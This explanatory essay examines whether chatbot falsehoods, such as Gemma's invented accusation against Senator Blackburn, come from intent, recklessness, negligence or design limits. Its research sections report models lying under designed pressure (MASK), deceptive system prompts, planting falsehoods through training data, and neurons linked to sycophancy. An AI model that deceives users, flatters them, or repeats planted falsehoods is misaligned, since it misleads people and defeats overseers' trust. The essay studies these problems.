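# Are AI hallucinations deliberate? Telling intent from negligence, incentives and design limits

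## Stating the accusation so that it can be tested

An AI hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) recounts cases in court filings, news articles and an airline's customer service. Developers describe these errors as a by-product of how the programs work, but some of the people harmed believe that somebody caused them on purpose. The disagreement matters legally because, in the United States, a politician or other public figure who sues over a false statement has to prove something about the defendant's state of mind.

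One such statement came from Gemma, a language model that Google releases for software developers to download and adapt. Marsha Blackburn (2025), a Republican US senator from Tennessee, described it in a letter to Google's chief executive on October 30. When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma produced a story in which a state trooper alleged, during a 1987 campaign for the state senate, that Blackburn had pressed him to get her prescription drugs and that their relationship involved non-consensual acts. It also produced links to purported news reports. According to Blackburn, no such trooper exists, nobody ever made the accusation, the campaign took place in 1998, and the links led to error pages or unrelated articles.

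A week later, Google vice president Karan Bhatia replied that these were "technical issues common to large-language models" and that Blackburn could see this by entering a non-partisan name, according to Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025). On that account, nobody built Gemma to produce the story. Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator who is suing over chatbot output about himself, takes the opposite view. In its summary of *Robby Starbuck*, an interview about false claims from Meta's chatbot, Public says he blames "human programming, not hallucinations".

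Those two positions can't both be true of the same output. But the argument between them tends to stay unresolved, because the accusers are usually making more than one accusation, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

### Where a human decision could enter

A language model generates text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next. Furze's *What are AI hallucinations?* uses the capital of France as an example. The model produces "Paris" because its training text overwhelmingly continues that way, not because it consults a store of facts. When a subject is rare or disputed, the likely continuation can differ from the true one, but the answer is just as fluent.

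Developers build such a program in stages. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer uses examples, ratings and tests to shape how the model responds, including how readily it answers "I don't know". Once the chatbot is in use, the developer starts every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the user usually does not see.

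A person who wanted a chatbot to call a particular senator a criminal could try at any of these points. One sentence in the system prompt might be enough. Post-training would take a set of examples containing the claim, and pretraining would take a batch of documents repeating it. Each method would normally leave behind text or files with a date and often an author, so an accusation of deliberate planting is unusually easy to check if somebody can get access to the records.

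### Three accusations and a defence

Public argument runs three accusations together, and the quarrel over Gemma touches on each of them without always making it outright.

The gravest accusation is planting, which means that someone at the company caused the model to produce this falsehood, or falsehoods about this kind of person. Starbuck's talk of human programming is an accusation of this kind. Blackburn's letter comes close by alleging a consistent pattern of bias against conservatives, but it leaves open whether the pattern is "intentional or the result of ideologically biased training data". Biased training data could produce the pattern without anyone planning it.

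A different accusation is that developers knowingly sell a product that fabricates, because doing so is profitable. After Google's reply, Blackburn told Axios that the company had known about Gemma's harmful hallucinations "for years but chose to turn a blind eye". Google had already acknowledged part of this. At a Senate hearing the day before Blackburn's letter, another Google vice president, Markham Erickson, testified that LLMs (large language models) "will hallucinate". It is still unclear how much the company knew about false accusations against real people, and why it released the model anyway.

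The accusation could also be one of carelessness. Blackburn called the episode a "catastrophic failure of oversight" and asked Google which tests, guardrails and content filters should have stopped the output, and why they had not. Those questions make sense even if nobody at Google ever considered the risk. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025) records a second letter, three weeks after the first, in which she complained that the company had not meaningfully responded.

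Google said in its defence that the errors are a limit of the engineering. Bhatia added that Google had not designed small open models like Gemma as factual assistants, and that problems arise when consumers use them and when a question contains a misleading premise. In *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google’s AI*, Castro (2025) sided with Google but acknowledged that the allegation was invented, and stressed that it came from Gemma, not Gemini, the company's main consumer product.

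This is a good defence against the planting accusation, because it explains how the error could arise without anyone planting it. It is much weaker against the other two accusations. A careful company might have kept an error from the public even if the language model could not avoid making it. After the complaint, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its web platform for developers, as Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* reported. The company could evidently control who had access to the model.

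### What the accuser has to show about a state of mind

Lawyers have words for these differences, and one invented case can illustrate them all. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells users that a dentist lost her licence for fraud.

Intent means acting in order to cause a false statement or the harm it does. An employee who writes the claim into the system prompt because of a grudge against the dentist is acting with intent.

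Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Suppose the company's own tests show, before release, that the chatbot often invents professional misconduct when a question contains a real person's name. Nobody at the company has heard of the dentist, but the head of the product reads the results and launches on schedule without a fix.

Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable developer would have taken, whether or not anyone noticed the risk. Here the company never tested what the chatbot produces about real people, although a reasonable developer would have. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2024) note in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* that practitioners regularly "red-team" their models, deliberately provoking bad output, including false accusations of serious misconduct. Developers nonetheless have an incentive not to test, because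 an accuser can later use what they learn against them, and without testing they can at least say they didn't know.

A design limit involves less fault than negligence. In this case, the developer ran the tests, trained the model to express uncertainty, and added filters, but the claim about the dentist still got through.

Actual malice is a misleading term in US defamation law, because it does not require ill will. It means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. As Public explains, the Supreme Court set this standard for public figures in *New York Times v. Sullivan* to protect open debate. If the dentist were a television celebrity, the standard would apply to her. Her lawyer might send the company an extract from the licensing register, and the employee who handles complaints might read it, accept that the claim is false, and let the chatbot go on producing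 it. Whether the employee likes her would make no difference, because the test concerns knowledge.

The test also applies to a particular statement. A company can know that some of its chatbot's answers are false without knowing that a given answer is, and much of the legal argument over chatbots is about whether this general knowledge is enough.

All of these words describe a mind, so an accuser also has to say whose. The model's mind is the least useful one to name. Shao holds that AI systems lack the intent or awareness needed to recognise a false statement as false. Philosophers can dispute that, but the answer currently makes no legal difference. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks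 for Companies*, defamation doctrine assumes an identifiable human speaker, so courts have to decide whether the owner, the developer or the business deploying the chatbot counts as the publisher.

What an employee knows or intends can also differ from what the company knows or intends. An engineer may tamper with a system prompt against company policy. Or one team may have the test results and another the complaints, so that no single person knows enough to be reckless. "They programmed it to lie" doesn't distinguish between these cases, so anyone who makes that claim should be ready to say who "they" are and what they did.

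Companies have sometimes found the confusion convenient. After its chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline would not honour, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The airline lost, as Schneier and Sanders recall in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026). The Prindle Institute (2026) accuses technology companies of arguing that their AIs are or are not responsible for their output, depending on which suits them. In moving to dismiss Starbuck's suit, Google's lawyers asked whether the user wanted information or was "engaging in adversarial testing", according to Mind Matters' *Does It Matter WHY a Chatbot Slanders You?*, which is sharply critical of the company.

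Schneier and Sanders argue that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". In their view, a company that would answer for a human writer's false summary should also answer for a chatbot's, and they accept that some AI products may not survive on those terms. They welcomed a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants American courts to impose responsibility as well. This is a serious position on who should pay, but it doesn't support the claim that anyone lied. A ruling that holds a company liable regardless of intent is not evidence of intent.

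### What the names take for granted

Part of the dispute about intent is over the word "hallucination". In people, a hallucination is involuntary, so the word suggests an innocent sufferer. Naomi Klein attacked the term in a Guardian essay in May 2023. Romero (2023), in *AI's Greatest Lie*, says she turned the word against the big technology companies and the chief executives promoting AI.

Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* that the word lets developers "off the hook". It shifts blame to a machine that feels nothing, when the error is a predictable failure of a known design. If he is right, "hallucination" obscures carelessness, or perhaps the sale of a product known to fail this way. Marwala does not allege a plot. The linguist Emily Bender, as Furze reports, objects to the word because perceiving is something minds do,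 and prefers "undesirable output".

The word "confabulation" also implies innocence, because a person who confabulates fills a gap in memory with a false story and believes it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a false answer that persists whatever the user changes at the time of asking, including the wording of the question and the settings that control randomness. Such a persistent falsehood may look as if someone planted it, but a gap in what the model learned can have the same effect.

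Blackburn uses "fabrication" as an accusation, and in everyday English the word implies a fabricator who knows what he is doing. Marwala instead offers "data-driven fabrication" as a neutral replacement for "hallucination", without implying that there is a fabricator.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as speech produced with indifference to truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. Furze thinks this term fits language models better than "hallucination" because the same process produces both right and wrong answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tries to measure this indifference with a "Bullshit Index". The paper reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training guided by people's ratings, is associated with more indifference to truth and more statements that are true but misleading. Routledge (2025), in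 *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, rejects the label, arguing that the critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims.

The term "bullshit" can mislead anyone judging a developer because it sounds so much like "reckless disregard for the truth". "Bullshit" describes how a program generates text, while "reckless disregard" describes what a person did about a known risk. A developer may work hard to improve the accuracy of a program that generates text without regard for the truth. If *Machine Bullshit* is right about training, it is fair to ask what developers knew when they chose their methods, but answering that requires evidence about the developers.

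Shao's framework shows how a definition can settle the question of intent too early. It arranges falsehoods in a ring by how much human agency went into them. Deliberate deception and badly written prompts sit at the bottom, errors caused by well-meant guardrails come next, and hallucinations sit at the top, where human control is minimal. Shao's example is a Google search summary that repeated an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. The framework is sensible for sorting cases whose cause is already known, but it can't show that a given falsehood was innocent, because Shao's definition of a hallucination already excludes planted falsehoods. An inquiry needs a definition that leaves the cause open, such as a plausible but false statement from a language model.

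### Whom people blame

Most people surveyed blame a company when a chatbot gives inaccurate information. YouGov's *Consumers hold companies responsible for AI chatbot errors* covered more than 18,000 people in 17 markets. Asked who is most to blame, 54% chose the company using the chatbot, 26% the company that developed it, and only 3% the customer.

Experimental evidence is messier. Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of business data. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user rather than to the company that deployed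 it. Some of this shift may reflect jurors scaling up everyone else's share to fill the gap, but in 26 of 95 verdicts it went beyond scaling. One juror first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the juror raised the victim's share to 25% and lowered the company's to 30%.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found in three studies that people who perceive a humanlike mind in an AI blame it more, and warned that it could become a scapegoat. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found at most a weak link between how much fault their jurors assigned to the AI and how much mind they saw in the systems they use every day. How a case is presented may also affect whom people blame. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot designs, when a model hid its reasoning, 13 participants held the model responsible,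 11 the company and 2 the user. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, made finer distinctions between the code, the programmer and the company's stakeholders.

For a court, the most relevant result is that participants in one study blamed a reckless developer and a negligent one about equally. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI that hacked bank accounts. In one version, the developer's tests had revealed the danger, but the developer released the system anyway to beat competitors. In another, the developer had skipped the tests. The comparison is imperfect because the user ordered the hacking in one version and only asked for money in the other, and hacking is very different from a false sentence about a senator. Still, the result suggests that people don't naturally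 distinguish between ignoring a known risk and never looking for one, and a verdict may depend on that distinction.

### What each explanation predicts

So the feeling that someone must have intended the error is poor evidence, as is the feeling that a machine simply malfunctioned. But the explanations would leave different evidence. Outsiders can examine the pattern of errors by putting questions to the chatbot, much as Bhatia invited Blackburn to do with other names. Seeing the instructions, training files and emails usually requires the company's cooperation or a court order. More than one explanation can also be true, since every language model has engineering limits, including one that a reckless company sells. A search that finds no planted instruction therefore clears the developer only of planting one.

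| Explanation | System prompt and training records | Pattern of false statements | Tests, emails and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone planted the falsehood (intent) | An instruction, example or document that carries the claim or singles out its subject | The same claim keeps returning, starts at a datable change, and spares comparable people | Messages about the target; an edit with an author; signs of concealment |
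| The company knowingly sold a product that fabricates (recklessness) | Nothing about the subject | Invented claims about many unrelated people | Test results or complaints that showed the risk, and a decision to release anyway for speed, cost or popularity |
| The company was careless (negligence) | Nothing about the subject | Invented claims about many unrelated people, including kinds that ordinary safeguards would catch | No tests on real names; complaints that nobody read; standard filters missing |
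| The error is a limit of the engineering (no fault) | Nothing about the subject; training that encourages the model to admit ignorance | Errors gather where reliable text is scarce, and similar models from careful developers make them too | Serious tests, known remedies in place, prompt correction after a warning |

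## Checking whether ordinary training explains the error

Google defended Gemma by saying that errors like this are common in large language models. Anyone judging an accusation that someone planted a falsehood should check that claim first, because a falsehood that ordinary training would have produced anyway is not evidence of planting.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how training produces falsehoods. The same four researchers published a revised version in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four worked at OpenAI, which has a stake in how people explain hallucination. But the core of the argument is a short proof that any mathematician can check, and its conclusions are less favourable to developers than Google's defence suggests.

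### How true text leads to false answers

Suppose every sentence in the training text is true. During pretraining, the model learns from that text to estimate how likely any given piece of writing is. A model that has been through pretraining but not post-training is called a base model.

Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a base model trained on enough English will spell correctly even in sentences nobody has written before. But it can't work out one person's birthday from a thousand other people's, because birthdays follow no such pattern. The model does learn that a date comes after "was born on", so it produces one. If the person's birthday never appeared in the training text, that date has roughly a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

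The proof shows that errors remain even if the training text contains plenty of "I don't know". Pretraining pushes the model to match the proportions of the text, so if writers usually follow "was born on" with a date, the model has to do so too. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything, or only recited its training documents, would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless as a model of language, which is what pretraining is meant to produce.

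### The link between generating and classifying

To put a number on this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with the apparently easier job of marking one as valid or not. In their imaginary test, half the statements are valid ones, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in real text, and the other half are errors, picked with equal probability from all the plausible false statements.

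Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| plausible false statements, the rule is to mark a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The bound is then:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a text the base model generates is false.
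- The misclassification rate is the share of the test that the model marks wrongly.
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. For one person's birthday there is one true date and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364.
- δ (delta) measures poor calibration. Take all the statements that the model rates above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between how often they turn up in the model's own output and how often they turn up in real text.

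A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. The term δ measures miscalibration in a weaker sense, and pretraining drives it towards zero. If the model gave that group of statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling the group's probabilities would improve the model's training score, so training would be incomplete.

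For example, if the misclassification rate is 0.10, |V|/|E| is 1/364 and δ is 0.01, the bound is 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.01, or about 0.187. So a base model that correctly sorts true birthdays from false ones nine times out of ten will generate a false one at least 18.7% of the time. Counting "I don't know" as a second valid answer raises |V|/|E| to 2/364 and lowers the bound only to about 18.5%.

The proof covers the two ways to mark a statement wrongly. One is to mark a false statement as valid. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but if it is marked valid, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the marking error rate.

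The other mistake is to mark a true statement as an error because the model gave it too little probability. A calibrated model gives its low-rated statements about the right total probability. The true statements in that group can't account for much of this total, since there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must therefore be on false statements. Subtracting |V|/|E| allows for the probability on the true statements, and subtracting δ allows for imperfect calibration.

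Suppose, as an extreme case, that one person's birthday is missing from the training text and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model marks every date as an error. That label is correct for all the false dates and wrong for the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. δ is zero here, and the bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

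### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can easily measure how well a commercial model would do on the imaginary test. A second result instead uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, which anyone who has that text can count. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them were of species seen only once, then roughly one in five of her next sightings should be of a species not yet on the list. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in a model's training data indicates how many similar facts are missing altogether. The model may still reproduce many of the once-only facts correctly.

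The floor is only about equal to the once-only share because the theorem subtracts three corrections from that share: 2/|E|, δ and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The result holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays, the first and last corrections total about one percentage point with a billion examples and about 12 points with a million, which would lower a 20% floor to about 8%. The rule therefore suits very large bodies of text.

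Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on this relationship. They trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films, and varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of once-only facts went from zero to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about zero to about 50%. That is half of what the simple rule suggests. The theorem permits it, because calibration got worse as rare facts became more common, but it is a reason not to read the once-only share as a forecast. (Two authors of the theorem reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.)

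Developers can also reduce false statements. In the same experiments, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples to deliberately worsen the model's calibration cut false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups.

Ordinary training can also cause errors about things that aren't rare. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes it hard for them to count letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, spelled the word out and got it right. Models are also notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though most titles should appear many times in training text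 because authors publicise their work. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. Another cause is that training text contains falsehoods, which a model can repeat.

### What the proof assumes, and why products can do better

The proof assumes a finite set of plausible statements, error-free training text, and a model with small δ. The once-only result also assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that each has one correct answer, chosen at random, and one way of writing it. Real text is messier, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise error rates.

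A bigger limitation for someone judging an accusation is that the theorem predicts that a base model will get many obscure facts wrong, but not what the wrong answers will be. It doesn't predict, for example, that a wrong answer about a senator will be a story about a state trooper and prescription drugs. On a bare yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone has accused a certain person of a crime, |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound falls to zero, so the theorem predicts nothing. (A separate theorem deals with multiple choice.) Accusations, unlike birthdays, also have a pattern to learn, since most people have never been publicly accused of rape. A company that cites the theorem in such a case has explained why its base model makes things up in general, but it still has to explain the particular falsehood.

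The theorem also applies only to base models, while the models companies sell have usually been through post-training. One of the preprint's headings reads "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." Its example is a program that never hallucinates because it answers only a fixed list of questions and calculator problems, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with the theorem because the program is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text, so δ is large and the bound no longer guarantees any errors. Similarly, a chatbot that often admits ignorance no longer matches the proportions of its training text, which lowers the minimum error rate the theorem implies.

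The *Nature* version shows how large the effect can be. On 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini abstained 2.6% of the time and gave wrong answers 76.8% of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% and was wrong on 20.8%. When the researchers added an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5%, and its error rate rose by more than 50 percentage points, to 76.7%. In June 2026, Anthropic described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly improved over the previous version.

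Kalai and colleagues call hallucination an unintended result of training and testing "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Part of their explanation is that most tests reward guessing, and people chose to score them that way.

### What researchers have found inside models

The theorem treats the model as a black box. Researchers have also examined the calculations inside a model and found something that seems to restrain guessing, as well as a way it can fail.

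Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time. The researchers identified groups of internal signals that tend to become active together on a recognisable subject, and traced which ones strengthen or suppress others. They were surprised to find that one group, which leads the model to reply that it lacks the information to answer, is active by default. When a question names somebody well covered in the training text, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal suppresses this group and the model answers. When the question is about which sport Michael Batkin plays, an unknown name, the group stays active and the model declines.

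The researchers then artificially switched on the "known answer" signals, and the model stated quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess. Nobody had put this into the model as a fact about Batkin. With the check that normally stops it from answering turned off, the model filled the gap with something plausible.

The same thing can happen without interference when a name is familiar but the model has little else about the person, because the name alone can be enough to suppress the refusal. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked about a less prominent researcher, it said it could not name one. If other models work similarly, the people most at risk are moderately well known and may also have reason to suspect a motive. They include local politicians, commentators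 and business owners with some press coverage.

This evidence covers one model from one company, and Anthropic concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. The evidence shows that an innocent mechanism exists, but not whether that mechanism produced a particular falsehood in another company's chatbot, and few outsiders could investigate that.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether hallucination can be detected from the activity of individual neurons, the small units of calculation in a neural network. They asked six models trivia questions ten times each. For every model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong, then looked for neurons whose activity distinguished the two sets. They needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, those neurons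 separated false answers from true ones with 83.6% accuracy on trivia, against 65.2% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, the figures were 95.9% and 58.2%. The method was less reliable elsewhere, and on the questions about invented things it did worse than random neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta.

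Turning these neurons up generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, drop correct answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to give users what they ask for, even when the result is untrue. This fits Google's remark that Gemma makes errors when a question contains a misleading premise, although the question about Blackburn only asked whether an accusation existed.

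The same neurons also predicted false answers in the base models, and post-training changed them less than it changed most other neurons. This is the result most relevant to intent, because it suggests that the tendency arises in pretraining, before anyone writes example answers or a system prompt. It also means that the developers' post-training left the tendency largely unchanged.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on two small Gemma models and got similar detection results. But 19 of the 22 neurons they identified behaved much like others the method had passed over, so the selection was partly arbitrary. Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points in one test and 0.9 in another. An accuser therefore can't argue that the company could have stopped hallucinations by switching off these neurons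 and chose not to.

### A model's error and a model's lie

People who accuse a chatbot of lying usually mean that it had stored the correct answer but gave a false one. Researchers can test for this to some extent.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test. An output counts as a lie when it contradicts the model's "belief" and someone is meant to accept the output as true. "Belief" here means only the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. A false belief counts as an inaccuracy.

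Each of the 1,500 examples tests a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers first give the model a prompt that creates a reason to misstate the fact, such as a request to write a press statement. They then ask about the same fact neutrally three times, adding indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. Another language model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares them. If the neutral answers disagree with one another, the researchers treat the model as having no belief on the matter, so the example can't count as a lie. In a check of 150 examples, hand-assigned labels agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

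Among the models Ren and colleagues tested, all since superseded, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). A company therefore can't show that its chatbot is honest by showing that it is well informed.

These percentages describe what happens under pressure that the researchers designed, not how often chatbots lie to ordinary users. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the probability of lying as the probability of an untrue answer given an intent to lie, and the researchers supply that intent through a system prompt, for example by telling the model to sell a product at any cost. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK. In one, the system prompt privately gives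 the model the true facts and encourages it to tell the user something else, which a dishonest company could also do. When a deployed chatbot contradicts what the same model answers without its system prompt, the natural next step is to find out what the system prompt contains and who wrote it.

Later results show that honesty under pressure varies widely between models and that developers can change it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives MASK honesty scores of around 45% for the coding model it assesses and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, counting refusals and cases where the model's belief was unknown as honest. A summary of *The MASK Benchmark* reports that telling models to always be honest improved scores by about 12%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised a Llama model's score from 53.6% to 81.2% by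 adjusting the model's internal signals as it generated text. Newer test sets cover more kinds of deception. Liar's Bench, described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), includes omissions and evasive answers that are true but irrelevant.

The weak point of these checks is that they depend on what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tries to detect knowing falsehoods from a model's internal signals, defines one as an asserted statement that the model believes to be false, but says it is difficult in general to tell whether a model believes something. One of its criteria is that training instilled the belief. That matters when someone is accused of planting a falsehood. Suppose an employee trains a model on a thousand documents repeating the false claim about the invented dentist's licence. The model will then repeat the claim even when asked neutrally. Its pressured and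 neutral answers will match, so a test like MASK will score it as honest but inaccurate, even though a person planted the falsehood deliberately.

A model's honesty doesn't show whether its developer was honest. A model can "sincerely", in this thin sense, repeat a falsehood that somebody planted in its training. It can also contradict its neutral answers because a user pressured it, with no wrongdoing by the company. Comparing pressured with neutral answers is a good way to detect a misleading instruction given at the time of use, but it doesn't help detect a falsehood planted in training.

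### Marks of an ordinary error

An outsider needs only access to the chatbot and its competitors to run these checks. It is best to turn off web search where possible, start a new conversation each time, keep the wording identical, and record the date and model version.

- The fact is rare. Base models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often, and do badly on dates that appear in one obituary or not at all. If reliable text about the person is thin, an invention needs no special explanation. A false answer about something well documented is more surprising, though invented references and miscounted letters show that it can be innocent. Mixed-up names are another ordinary cause.
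- The answer changes on repetition. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (or 7 March for the first, since the model wrote "03-07"). The true date is in autumn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports the same behaviour from a widely used chatbot asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Scatter like this is what guessing looks like. Being wrong every time proves little, since Gao and colleagues easily collected 1,000 questions per model with ten wrong answers out of ten. The same specific accusation, with the same details, in conversation after conversation deserves a closer look, although a false article in the training text could also cause it.
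- Rival models make similar errors. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT produced "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong in the same way, and their inventions had nothing in common, which is the usual result when competitors fill the same gap independently. If rivals instead produce the same false detail, the likeliest source is something they all trained on. A detailed falsehood that only one company's products keep producing is the result that ordinary training explains least well.

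## Checking what developers are rewarded for

After pretraining, a base model tends to guess about rare facts, but the developer can try to teach it to say "I don't know" during post-training. If the finished chatbot still guesses, an accuser can reasonably ask whether the developer gained something by leaving it that way. Developers compete for test scores, good ratings and customers, and a confident guess can sometimes help them more than admitting ignorance.

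### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about a date. It scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing still scores higher on average when the chance of being right is only 1 in 365.

In the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that on any test that gives zero for abstaining and full marks for some possible answer, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. At least one answer must have some chance of being right, so giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

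Scores affect models because developers compare them when choosing training data, methods and designs, and when choosing which version to release. If the scores count only right answers, each of these choices tends to favour the version that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests in mid-2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to score replies to real user requests out of 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. Google and OpenAI published their models' results on several of the ten tests.

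The traditional remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. An examiner who wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t can deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. The 30% guess now scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so the model does better to abstain. At 80% confidence it scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and answering is worthwhile. With t = 0.5 the deduction is one point, as in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

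### Tests that state the penalty

A model should be more cautious when the stakes are higher. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open-rubric" tests, which include the scoring rule with each question. For example, the rule might be that a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure.

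They tried the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. As a simple safeguard, they also had each model answer each question twice, compare its answers, and abstain if they disagreed.

Without a stated scoring rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question included a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard improved every model's score. GPT-5, for example, went from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question. When the stated penalty was zero, the researchers had the safeguard pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, and scores rose slightly.

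Telling the models the penalty for an error didn't make them cautious enough by itself. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Apparently their developers had not trained them to adjust their caution to the size of the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues accept that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. An open-rubric test can show that a model can hold back when told to, but someone asking a chatbot about a neighbour won't include a scoring rule.

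### OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues published a comparison on OpenAI's website that shows how accuracy scores can hide large differences in error rates. On SimpleQA, the company's older o4-mini model abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. Its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model was two points more accurate but made nearly three times as many errors.

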